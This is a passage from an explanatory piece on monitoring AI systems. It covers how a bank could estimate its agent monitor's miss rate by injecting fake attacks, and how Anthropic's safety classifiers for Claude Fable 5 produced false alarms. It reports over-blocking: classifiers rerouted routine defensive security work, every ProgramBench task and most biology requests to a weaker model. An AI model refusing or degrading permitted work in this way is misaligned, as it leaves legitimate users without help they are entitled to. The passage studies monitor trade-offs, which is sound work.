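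False alarms do less harm when the automatic response is mild. Besides sending a code, the bank could hold a refund for an hour or pass the session to a version of the agent that can answer questions but can't move money. These steps would deny a fraudster the opportunity while delaying an honest customer only a little, so the bank can use a lower threshold than it could if every alarm froze an account.

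None of these measures shows how many attacks the monitor misses. Random checks of unflagged sessions hardly help, because misses are so rare. At a 99% detection rate, the monitor misses one attack every ten days. If staff read 1,000 unflagged sessions a day, they would find a missed attack about once every 2.7 years.

The bank can estimate how many attacks the monitor misses by adding its own fake attacks to the traffic. If the monitor flags 285 of 300, the detection rate for attacks of that kind is 95%, give or take about 2.5 percentage points. Axelsson describes a 1999 study that similarly inserted intrusions into system calls recorded during normal activity. The method tests only attacks the bank has thought of. In a US military evaluation that Axelsson also discusses, detection rates fell sharply when the attacks were new to the detectors.

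Fake attacks can also test the reviewers, provided the reviewers don't know which sessions are fake. The bank must make sure no fake attack triggers a real refund, and it should remove the fake sessions from the data it uses for baselines and retraining.

### False alarms on deployed models

AI companies publish a few figures relevant to false alarms. In early 2025, Anthropic reported that a set of safety classifiers had increased refusals on a sample of real traffic by 0.38 percentage points. In January 2026, it described a staged version, in which a check that uses little compute passes suspicious exchanges to one that uses more. This version refused 0.05% of real traffic. At the bank's volume, those figures would mean 380 and 50 refusals a day.

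When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it accepted a much higher rate. Its classifiers look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model. Anthropic sends flagged requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and tells the user. It said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and that it had tuned the safeguards conservatively to release the model quickly.

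The 5% includes requests that the classifiers were right to block (The Hacker News, 2026), so it is only an upper bound on the share of sessions that false alarms disrupted, not a false-alarm rate. It is also an average over all users. If 3% of sessions came from biologists and the classifiers flagged every one, the overall figure could still be below 5%, even though the biologists could hardly use the model.

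Some evidence suggests that the fallbacks were concentrated in this way. Anthropic deliberately sent most biology and chemistry requests to the weaker model. In June, CSO reported that routine defensive work by Rob T. Lee, research chief at the security training organisation SANS Institute, was rerouted in early tests. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article, every task on the ProgramBench benchmark triggered the fallback.

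The same article gives a rough idea of how much a fallback lowers performance. On Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of tasks for agents, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks rerouted to Opus 4.8 and 22.0% overall, which implies that about 15% of tasks were rerouted. The five-point gap may partly reflect harder tasks, but it is much smaller than the loss from refusing the tasks outright, which would have scored zero.

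*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Anthropic expected many false alarms but accepted them because misuse in biology could be catastrophic, and because waiting for a better classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months. By August, Anthropic had cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests by rewriting the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulting experts and retraining the classifier. Moving a threshold to reduce false alarms increases misses, but a classifier that better distinguishes harmless from dangerous questions can reduce both. Anthropic says the new version still generally catches dangerous requests, though it gives no miss rate. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design continued to go to a weaker model, so professional biologists benefited much less than people asking about their blood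 tests.

Telling users about a safeguard can increase false alarms. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Anthropic's apology for hiding some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic had hidden them because attackers can't easily probe hidden safeguards, so it could target them narrowly and have very few false alarms. It later called this "the wrong tradeoff" and made the safeguards visible, warning that false alarms would increase while it improved the classifiers.

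False alarms can also cost Anthropic's honest customers money. To disrupt coordinated attacks, Anthropic charges for some requests that its classifiers block before the model has written anything, according to a company help page. It does this only for biology, copying and the development of advanced AI models, the categories where it says false alarms were rarest as of September 2026.
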